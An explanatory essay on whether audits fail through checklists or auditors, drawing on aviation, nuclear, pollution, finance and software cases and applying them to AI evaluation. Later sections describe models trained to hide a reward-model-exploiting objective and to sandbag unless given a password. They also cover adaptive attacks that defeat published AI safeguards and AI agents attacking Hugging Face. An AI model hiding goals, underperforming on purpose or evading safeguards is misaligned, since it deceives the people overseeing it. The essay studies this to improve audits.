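The Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, wrong readings from one sensor activated MCAS soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

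Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but relied on the pilots to correct it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the assumptions behind this. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so the surface would move just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

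The three-second figure for pilot reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews constantly watched their autopilots. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no research to support the figure. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

The first pilots to encounter the fault in service also faced a more confusing situation than Boeing had tested. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing moved the tail surface in a simulator as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the same failure also shook the captain's control column as a stall warning and triggered alerts about conflicting speed and altitude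 readings.

Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each one. During the last six minutes of the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric controls for the tail surface and landed safely. Pilots' responses varied much more than Boeing allowed for by assuming a fixed four-second response.

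FAA rules required Boeing to examine what it had changed and anything the change affected. Boeing had not changed the sensor, so the review did not reconsider it, although both crashes seem to have involved the sensor's interaction with MCAS. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version. But during flight tests they extended it to low speeds without updating the safety assessment. Christopher Hart, who led JATR, wrote that as systems interact in unforeseeable ways, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

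Another fault in the certification process was that the FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's approval unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. JATR also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's staff. Even an independent inspector could have accepted the four-second assumption, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. But JATR believes that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded further analysis, because MCAS used the tail surface in a new way. Better inspectors might therefore have caught the problem despite the old assumptions.

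In 2001, an advisory group recommended updating the main rule on the safety of aircraft systems, but the FAA had not done so when it certified the MAX. JATR calls the guidance that remained in place "geriatric". The FAA issued the new rule in 2024.

The FAA (2022) lists several safety issues with MCAS, including its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the tail. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they show too steep an angle. These changes mostly protect against the same accident. The NTSB also asked the FAA for better ways to check assumptions about pilots, including how they respond to several alerts at once. This change is more general and could help with a fault nobody has yet imagined.

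### The tsunami at Fukushima

Nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand a set of specified events, called the design basis. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, the design basis included a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from an earthquake in Chile had reached nearby in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011, waves of about 14 metres flooded the site and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

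A short record can easily omit a rare, large tsunami. If one comes every thousand years on average, a 50-year record has a 95% chance of containing none. A nuclear plant that operates for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one. With ten such plants on separate coasts, the chance that at least one is hit is about 33%.

TEPCO had more than a short record to rely on. Geologists had found sand that a great tsunami left far inland in 869. In 2002, a government research body said a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen off Fukushima. TEPCO's staff calculated in 2008 that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but the company asked for further study instead of building defences. It told the regulator about this figure only four days before the disaster.

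The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake, and waves of about 13 metres reached it. Its planners had taken the tsunami of 869 into account and built almost 15 metres above sea level, and the reactors shut down safely. The Fukushima accident is poor evidence against learning from the past, because the plant's operator, TEPCO, ignored the older record and treated the tsunami height in its design as settled.

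After the 2011 Fukushima accident, regulators put much more effort into planning for events more severe than plants were designed to withstand. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for the loss of normal power and cooling, whatever the cause. Operators now keep portable pumps and generators in protected places and can call for more from regional centres. Fukushima gives some support to this approach, because one air-cooled generator in a separate building survived the flood and workers used it to help cool two of the plant's reactors. But such accidents are so rare that there is little evidence of how well the new equipment would work in one.

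AI developers could similarly rehearse cutting off an AI agent's network access and accounts without specifying why it had become dangerous. An auditor could check how long this took and whether the company could still operate. The exercise would not require anyone to predict the new threat, but it would assume that the people and systems responsible for cutting off the agent could still do so.

### Why air travel became so safe

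Aviation also provides the best evidence that learning from past events works. When JATR reported, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had recorded one passenger death in more than ten years. Much of this safety came from rules written after accidents. An airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, and the FAA then required devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. After an airliner and a small plane collided over California in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns of other aircraft. Better engines and navigation also helped.

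Even in aviation, regulators can miss a lesson that is already in their data. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), the text of a bill, recounts that investigators blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and for failing to review its routes and data regularly or act on recommendations. The data included more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners in about three years.

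Congress then began, as usual, to write rules based on the accident. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* links a provision on collision-avoidance equipment to a numbered recommendation from the investigators. The danger was already well known, but the FAA did not act until the crash forced it to.

### Whether AI development meets the same conditions

Aviation's method needs many similar events for investigators to recognise a pattern and see whether a new rule works. Some AI failures, such as prompt injections and faulty code, are common enough for this, and developers can replay many of them as tests. Serious AI incidents are too few and too varied. If developers release 50 major models and none causes a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be almost 6%, because at that level of risk, 50 safe releases in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Airlines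 make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a very small risk shows up in their records.

Lessons from past events also stay useful for longer when technology changes slowly. Boeing was still selling versions of its 1967 aircraft, the 737, half a century later, but even small changes in the 737 MAX made old assumptions unsafe. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including aircraft certification, and counts advanced AI among the fastest-evolving technologies. AI's potential harms are also hard to estimate. Brundage and colleagues point out that people can change how they use an AI system even if the developer doesn't change the model. One advantage of AI is that a developer can update its software in days, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

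Society can also learn from failures only if it survives them. Even when a plane crash kills everyone on board, investigators can recover the flight recorders and use what they learn to make later flights safer. Society has survived all AI incidents so far, including the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether it would survive the worst accidents people fear, such as a permanent loss of control over an advanced system. Developers would have to learn how to prevent those from near misses, and the collision near Washington shows that an organisation can easily record thousands of near misses without acting on them.

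Risk assessment based on past events also works better when the danger does not adapt. Ground-proximity warnings on airliners do not change the terrain, but hijackers can change their methods in response to security measures. Before September 2001, American crews were trained to cooperate with hijackers, because most earlier hijackers had wanted to negotiate or go somewhere else. The attackers of 11 September wanted to use the aircraft as weapons, and the established advice helped them. AI developers face human attackers who can adapt in the same way, and perhaps models that behave differently under test. Accidental failures, such as faulty code, are more like the fixed hazards that airlines face.

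## Whether audits fail because of the list or because of the auditor

When a company passes an audit and then causes a disaster, either the checklist left out the danger or the auditor passed the company despite it. If auditors are lenient with the companies that pay them, governments could keep the checklists and change who hires the auditors. That wouldn't help if the checklist left out the danger, because an honest auditor would have passed the company too.

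One can separate the two explanations by asking what an honest and competent auditor would have concluded from the same list. In the earlier invented calculation, the honest auditor passed 20% of unprotected developers if the threat was on the list and 90% if it was not. Suppose a lenient auditor passes 60% and 94% instead. If an observer starts out 50% confident that a developer is protected against the listed threat, a pass raises that confidence to 61% with the lenient auditor and 83% with the honest one. For the unlisted threat, the same observer ends up at 50% with the lenient auditor and only 51% with the honest one.

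### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits and measures the pollution in each of three seasons. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The rules already let the regulator strike off auditors who cheated, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

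The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random and randomly assigned each an auditor. The other 240 plants went on hiring their own. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the assigned auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

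Towards the end, the colleges also checked some of these 240 plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of their readings.

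Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Some firms audited plants with and without the new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution independently. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

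Honest audits hardly raised the share of readings within the legal limits, because nearly all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its worst penalties for these plants. Those at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants just above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that a higher fee alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money or given some of it back to the plant.

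The checklist thus went from nearly worthless to quite informative without any change to its items. But it covered only eight well-known pollutants, five in water and three in air, and the colleges could expose a false reading by taking another with the same instruments. If a plant had started using a dye chemical that was poisonous in tiny amounts, it could still have met all eight limits, and the repeat visits would have missed the chemical because the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors. The experiment did not test whether better incentives help against a novel threat.

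### Good reports before disasters

A dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The previous year, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared it stable. The waste behind the dam had turned to liquid, a well-known danger that was on the inspectors' list. They had assessed it and calculated a safety factor (the dam's strength divided by the load on it) of 1.09, while specialists recommended at least 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, the mine's owner, Vale, had replaced another consultancy that refused to accept a similarly low figure. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. An inspector that did not need Vale's business would probably have refused to declare the dam stable.

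It is less clear whether the list or the auditor failed in Facebook's case. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Facebook had known since December 2015 that an outside researcher's app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The app had collected data on up to 87 million people.

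Misuse of data by outside apps was a familiar danger and had been part of the FTC's original case. But Facebook designed the controls that the assessor tested, and for years its rules had allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, even if those friends had never installed the apps. An honest assessor could have confirmed that Facebook followed its own rules without asking whether they were adequate. After the scandal, the FTC addressed both the auditor and the list. It took the power to approve and remove the assessor, barred assessors from relying mainly on the word of Facebook's managers, and prescribed more of the privacy programme itself.

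Credit-rating agencies also had both problems before 2008. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. The policy researcher Keller Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support him. In one, the team that monitored an agency's existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

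The agencies' models were also wrong. Suppose a security loses money only if two pools of mortgages both fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the pools fail independently, the risk is 0.25%, but if they always fail together, because only a nationwide fall in house prices causes either to fail, it is 5%. Defaults were on the agencies' list, but their models greatly underestimated how many could happen at once. Honest analysts using those models would still have given top grades to many bad securities, though probably to fewer than the agencies did.

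In July 2011, an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior". Melons from the farm then caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed 33 people. The farm itself had hired the audit company. Federal inspectors later found pools of water and equipment that was hard to clean, which food-safety audits ordinarily cover. The auditor had noted that the farm washed its melons without a disinfectant, but the audit company treated federal advice on this as optional. Investigators knew of no earlier listeria outbreak from whole melons. The farm would probably have scored lower with a stricter auditor and might have failed under a stricter list.

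### Delve, LiteLLM and two attacks

Delve, an American start-up, helps companies obtain security certificates quickly. In March 2026, a whistleblower accused it of generating fraudulent audit reports and fabricating evidence of controls for hundreds of customers, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal*. If this is true, the reports existed before anyone had properly examined the companies. Digital Today reports that Delve's founder denied the allegations and offered customers free re-audits.

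Delve's customers included LiteLLM, which makes widely used open-source software for connecting programs to AI models. TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website advertised both a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. On 24 March 2026, two LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the public store for Python software, contained malware that stole passwords and other credentials. The releases were available for about three hours (Zhu, 2026, *SOC 2 Won't Save You From Supply Chain Attacks*). The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used (Apostol, *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*).

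This was a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the victim trusts, and the list covered such attacks in general terms. Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* names four relevant SOC 2 criteria, including one that requires companies to authorise and test changes to their software. A genuine audit might therefore have found a weakness. But nobody has established that the allegations against Delve are true of LiteLLM's audits, or that a better auditor would have prevented the attack.

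LiteLLM then left Delve. On 30 March, its chief executive announced that the company would renew both certificates with help from Vanta, a rival of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). By the end of May, LiteLLM had a new SOC 2 Type 2 report (LiteLLM, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*). That notice mentions ISO 27001 only as a certificate LiteLLM was working to renew, so the certificate's status in the autumn is uncertain.

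In October, attackers attacked LiteLLM again. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen login tokens for GitHub, where many developers store their code, to submit and approve malicious packages. Microsoft's researchers confirmed that version 1.107.0 stole credentials through code that ran whenever Python started (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*).

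| Date in 2026 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Advertised, obtained through Delve | Advertised, obtained through Delve | First attack |
| End of May | New report available | Renewal under way | None |
| October | New report already issued | Uncertain | Second attack |

LiteLLM was attacked again in October after replacing its auditor but keeping the same list. This is very weak evidence that the list was at fault, because it comes from one company and two different attacks. The October attack does show that a rule requiring approval for each release gives little protection when an intruder can also approve it. An auditor who sampled past releases could have found an approval for every one without noticing that an intruder could also have approved them.

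### Sorting the cases

The table below applies the question about an honest auditor to these cases and to some from earlier sections.

| Case | Was the hazard on the list? | Who chose the auditor or ran the test? | Would an honest auditor with the same list have objected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | Yes | The factory | Yes |
| Brumadinho dam | Yes | The mine's owner | Probably |
| Jensen Farms | Partly | The farm | To some of it |
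| Credit ratings | Yes, but the models understated it | The bank selling the security | To some securities |
| Facebook | Partly | Facebook | Perhaps |
| LiteLLM, March | In general terms | LiteLLM, through Delve | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, October | In general terms | LiteLLM | Unknown |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly | Boeing staff did much of the approval for the regulator | Perhaps |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Yes, with an outdated model | The regulator, by a fixed formula | No |
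| New York hiring software | No, for age and disability | The employer or the software's seller | No |

Auditors' dependence on the companies they audited explains much of the failure in the first four rows. A more honest auditor would not have changed the result in the last two. The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is an especially useful example because its published formula left little room for leniency, and it still failed.

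Well-known audit scandals probably exaggerate the importance of the auditor. Investigators can blame an auditor for missing a danger only if the auditor should have known about it. When a company passes an audit and then suffers something nobody had imagined, people tend to call it bad luck, and the case rarely appears in discussions of failed audits. A collection of scandals will therefore overrepresent hazards that were already on the list, and it also omits the companies that deserved their good reports.

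### Who pays and who publishes

AI evaluators mostly work under contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares evaluators to credit rating agencies. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

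*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) develops this idea in detail. Each leading AI company would put perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to another company after a set period. One $10 million contribution would pay for ten audits at $1 million each, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues give for the second of their four levels. Koivula and Tlaie model their plan on the German TÜV associations, which began inspecting steam boilers in the 19th century. TÜV SÜD belongs to the same tradition, whose long history of independent inspection did not prevent the failure at Brumadinho.

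Paying auditors from a common pool would remove only part of their dependence on developers. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI still controls its staffing and access. In Gujarat, the plants lost control over both the fee and the choice of auditor. In a comparable reform for AI, a fund or regulator would have to choose the evaluator, and the developer would have to be unable to withdraw access after a bad report.

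Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for exploiting a weakness, but they could also use this influence to hide embarrassing results. An investor's opinion column in Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert decide on redactions. The published report would still have to include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for the redactions and any serious disagreement with the company.

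Independence matters even more when auditors look for threats outside the list. A Gujarat auditor reported a number that somebody else could check, but an AI evaluator who concludes that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is making a judgement, and it is much harder to prove that a judgement was too lenient. An evaluator who finds an unlisted danger can also leave it out of the report without breaking any rule. Better incentives could therefore help against new threats, if the auditor has enough freedom to find them.

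### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff to tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and keeping models under human control. OpenAI told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

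After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR staff and a Redwood researcher work in its offices for six days (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). Korbak, their main technical contact, wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Korbak believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

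Balesni similarly says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The three researchers wrote in their open letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

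OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a safety organisation. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but one of the company's November agreements was with METR.

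The effect on other employees may matter more for audits than the merits of the three cases. An auditor with a checklist can ask for each document by name and will notice a refusal, but an auditor looking for something unlisted often needs an employee to mention that a model did something odd. If employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less, and the auditor won't know what is missing. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce this problem and still let the company punish real leaks.

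### Competing verifiers

Scholl thinks the market for licensed verifiers would repeat the failure of the rating agencies. Under the plan Fathom promotes, a developer would choose its own verifier and gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl expects the verifiers to apply the lowest standard the government accepts and to compete on speed and cost. Customers might not object, because they would bear only a small part of the harm from an unsafe AI system and might prefer a developer that spent its money on new features. Scholl also doubts that punishment would deter a lenient verifier. The accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and the rating agencies faced penalties years after they made their profits.

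Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. But Scholl argues that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue partly from expertise. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's law on verification standards, told a meeting of evaluators and UN officials that companies would face people who "understand the technology" and would hold them accountable. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that separate verifiers would "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Neither argument addresses Scholl's objection about incentives. The supporters' better answer is the licence itself, because a verifier that fails to meet the government's standards can lose its whole business.

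They can also cite the Gujarat experiment in reply. Auditors there could not compete for clients among the plants under the new rules, but they still competed for the accuracy bonus. So random assignment need not end competition if someone other than the client rewards good work. In a separate study of the same market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even when plants chose them.

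How well a licence deters leniency depends on the chance of losing it. Suppose a verifier has ten clients that each pay it $2 million a year. Strict audits would drive away three of them and cost it $6 million a year. Losing its licence would cost it $200 million, or ten years of fees. If the government revokes licences only after a catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance each year that one of the ten clients causes one, leniency has an expected cost of $2 million a year and is more profitable than strictness. If the government also repeats some of the verifier's tests, and has a 10% chance each year of exposing a lenient one, the expected cost of leniency rises to at least $20 million a year and strict audits become more profitable.

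Such checks would work for dangers the government already knows how to test for. The government could catch a verifier that reported a false result, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. But a verifier that honestly ran every required test but looked for nothing else would pass every check.

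## Whether open-ended tests find what fixed tests miss

The best way to see what open-ended tests, such as red-teaming, add to fixed tests is to look at safeguards that have undergone both. There are examples from nuclear plants, airports, banks and AI developers, but only some include failure rates.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve a written security plan before an American nuclear plant can operate, and its inspectors regularly check that the plant follows the plan. In 1991, the NRC also began staging mock attacks. A team tried to reach the safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor, while the plant's guards tried to stop them.

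GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 80 of these tests. In 35 of them, the plant relied on the defences in its approved plan, and the guards lost at least one mock attack in 19 (54%). In the other 45, the plant had added guards, training or barriers for the test, and the guards lost at least once in 10 (22%). So a plant could have everything its plan required and still probably lose at least one attack. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the plants that prepared more may have had better security to begin with.

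The inspections were more reassuring. In 2000 and 2001, inspectors recorded 72 security violations and classed all of them as too minor to require a written response. One was a guard sleeping on duty for more than half an hour, at a plant that the NRC rated as meeting its security objectives. The fault was the inspectors' leniency rather than a gap in their checklist, since they had noticed the problem. GAO did not match each plant's inspection rating with its result in the mock attack. The NRC replied that the issues were relatively minor and that GAO had overlooked changes since September 2001.

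One objection to such tests is that the attackers know too much. In the current exercises, NRC staff and active-duty special forces plan the attack after NRC staff tour the site and read its security procedures. Few real attackers would know as much unless an employee helped them. But the tests before 2001 also favoured the guards. Plants had up to a year's notice. The attackers were off-duty guards and managers with no training in offence, and some may have wanted the plant to win, so a trained team might have beaten more plants.

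The failure rate is now much lower. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists two ineffective exercises out of 33 in 2025, and NRC figures for 2023 show one out of 35. That is about 4% over the two years, but with so few exercises the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 12%. The 4% isn't directly comparable with the 54%, because GAO counted tests in which the guards lost at least once, while the NRC counts single exercises.

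Even a severe critic accepts that security has improved. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Lyman (2026) accuses the NRC of dismantling its oversight. He estimates that 5 to 10% of plants still fail the mock attacks each year, compared with 27 of the 57 tested by 1998. The mock attacks probably contributed to the improvement by showing plants what to repair. But the NRC also tightened its requirements after 2001, and plants have had many years to learn what the exercises are like. During one exercise that GAO observed for *Nuclear Power Plants*, a lapse in secrecy may have helped the guards.

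Ordinary inspections also found problems that a mock attack would probably have missed. Twenty-six cybersecurity inspections at nuclear plants in 2025 produced 41 findings, about two-thirds of that year's total. An armed team trying to get past guards and barriers would have had little reason to examine the computers.

The mock attackers also had to stay within the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. Lyman says that nobody had foreseen hijacked airliners as a threat to nuclear plants before September 2001, and that the NRC never required defences against attacks from the air. Letting the mock attackers choose any route on the ground would not have revealed that danger.

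The exercises may soon become less independent. The NRC plans to stop running its own after 2028 and instead observe one exercise run by the plant. Lyman objects that this gives plants too many opportunities to help their own guards win.

### Airport checkpoints and banks

Airport screeners in the United States also must pass fixed checks. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) lists 40 hours of classroom training, 60 hours of training on the job and a set of certification tests. In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security secretly tested checkpoints at eight airports. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, testified in *TSA* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport.

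The official failure rate is classified. Techdirt's *TSA* gives an unofficial figure of 96% for an earlier round of tests. Even without a reliable percentage, the results are informative because the auditors had no special knowledge or training. A checkpoint that fails against them will probably fail against many other people, whereas a plant that fails against special forces may still be safe from most attackers.

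Roth's auditors tested each checkpoint as a whole and found failures in technology, procedures and people. A checkpoint with a certified screener and an approved machine can still miss a weapon if nobody follows up on the machine's alarm. Testing each part separately might not reveal this.

According to Defense Daily, Roth told Congress that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had already got similar results from its own covert tests. But GAO reports that in 2015 the TSA found one of its two covert testing programmes unreliable, with pass rates that were probably too high. Keeping a test secret and giving testers freedom therefore doesn't guarantee accurate results.

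The airport tests also led to less obvious improvement than the nuclear plant tests. Roth's office found no improvement in the screening of checked bags between 2009 and 2014, despite more than $550 million of investment. GAO later noted that covert tests in 2017 again found deficiencies in screeners' performance. The agency had received repeated warnings about the same kind of weakness, so its difficulty was fixing it.

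Banks are a milder case. The Bank of England publishes summaries of its threat-led CBEST tests without naming the firms or giving a failure rate. The summaries describe weak passwords, badly stored credentials, excessive access rights, out-of-date or poorly configured systems, and networks with too little separation. The firms were already supervised and had large security teams, yet many of these weaknesses fall under the five Cyber Essentials controls, which a small company is supposed to have in place.

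These testers mostly found familiar kinds of problems. Screeners exist to stop prohibited items, and banks already know about weak passwords. The results are good evidence that open-ended tests can reveal when a listed safeguard fails or doesn't work together with the others, but much weaker evidence that such tests reveal threats nobody had considered.

### Defences for AI models

Researchers can run a fixed test on an AI safeguard and then try an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted with knowledge of that safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published safeguards and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

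This comparison is cleaner than the nuclear one because both figures concern the same defences. A low rate in the original test was almost no evidence of protection against an opponent who adapts. The researchers adjusted existing ideas to each defence and did not need a fundamentally new kind of attack, so an auditor could have known about every general technique and still have been wrong about the result.

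Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Some of the defences might still stop a casual attacker, and a developer with several safeguards would have more protection than any one of these defences provides. But an auditor who reports a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test should at least say which attackers the figure covers.

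### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. The organisers know what the flaw is, which is rarely true in a real audit, so they can measure how well the auditors perform.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known game. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned to add chocolate to recipes because documents in its training data claimed that reward models scored such recipes higher. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. They searched the training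 data, studied the model's internal workings and tried unusual prompts, including some that led it to write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team, which could only question the model through an ordinary interface, failed.

None of the teams had a checklist item about chocolate or reward models, so the result is fairly direct evidence that open-ended investigation can find an unlisted flaw. It is weaker evidence that access matters, because if access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a 25% chance that it would be the team with restricted access.

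There are good reasons to think access did matter. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had already explained in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* why auditors with black-box access, who can only enter inputs and read outputs, are likely to miss flaws. A model can receive practically unlimited inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. If a flaw appears only after a rare phrase, they will probably never enter that phrase. Auditors with the weights can search for such triggers more efficiently or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and those with the training data may see where to look. In early 2024, outside auditors of leading models had mostly black-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) found in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that this was still usual a year later. The evaluators who joined Anthropic in late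 2026 have far more access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a later, much harder game to test whether auditors could tell which models were hiding their abilities. The organisers' red team produced five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The red team gave some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

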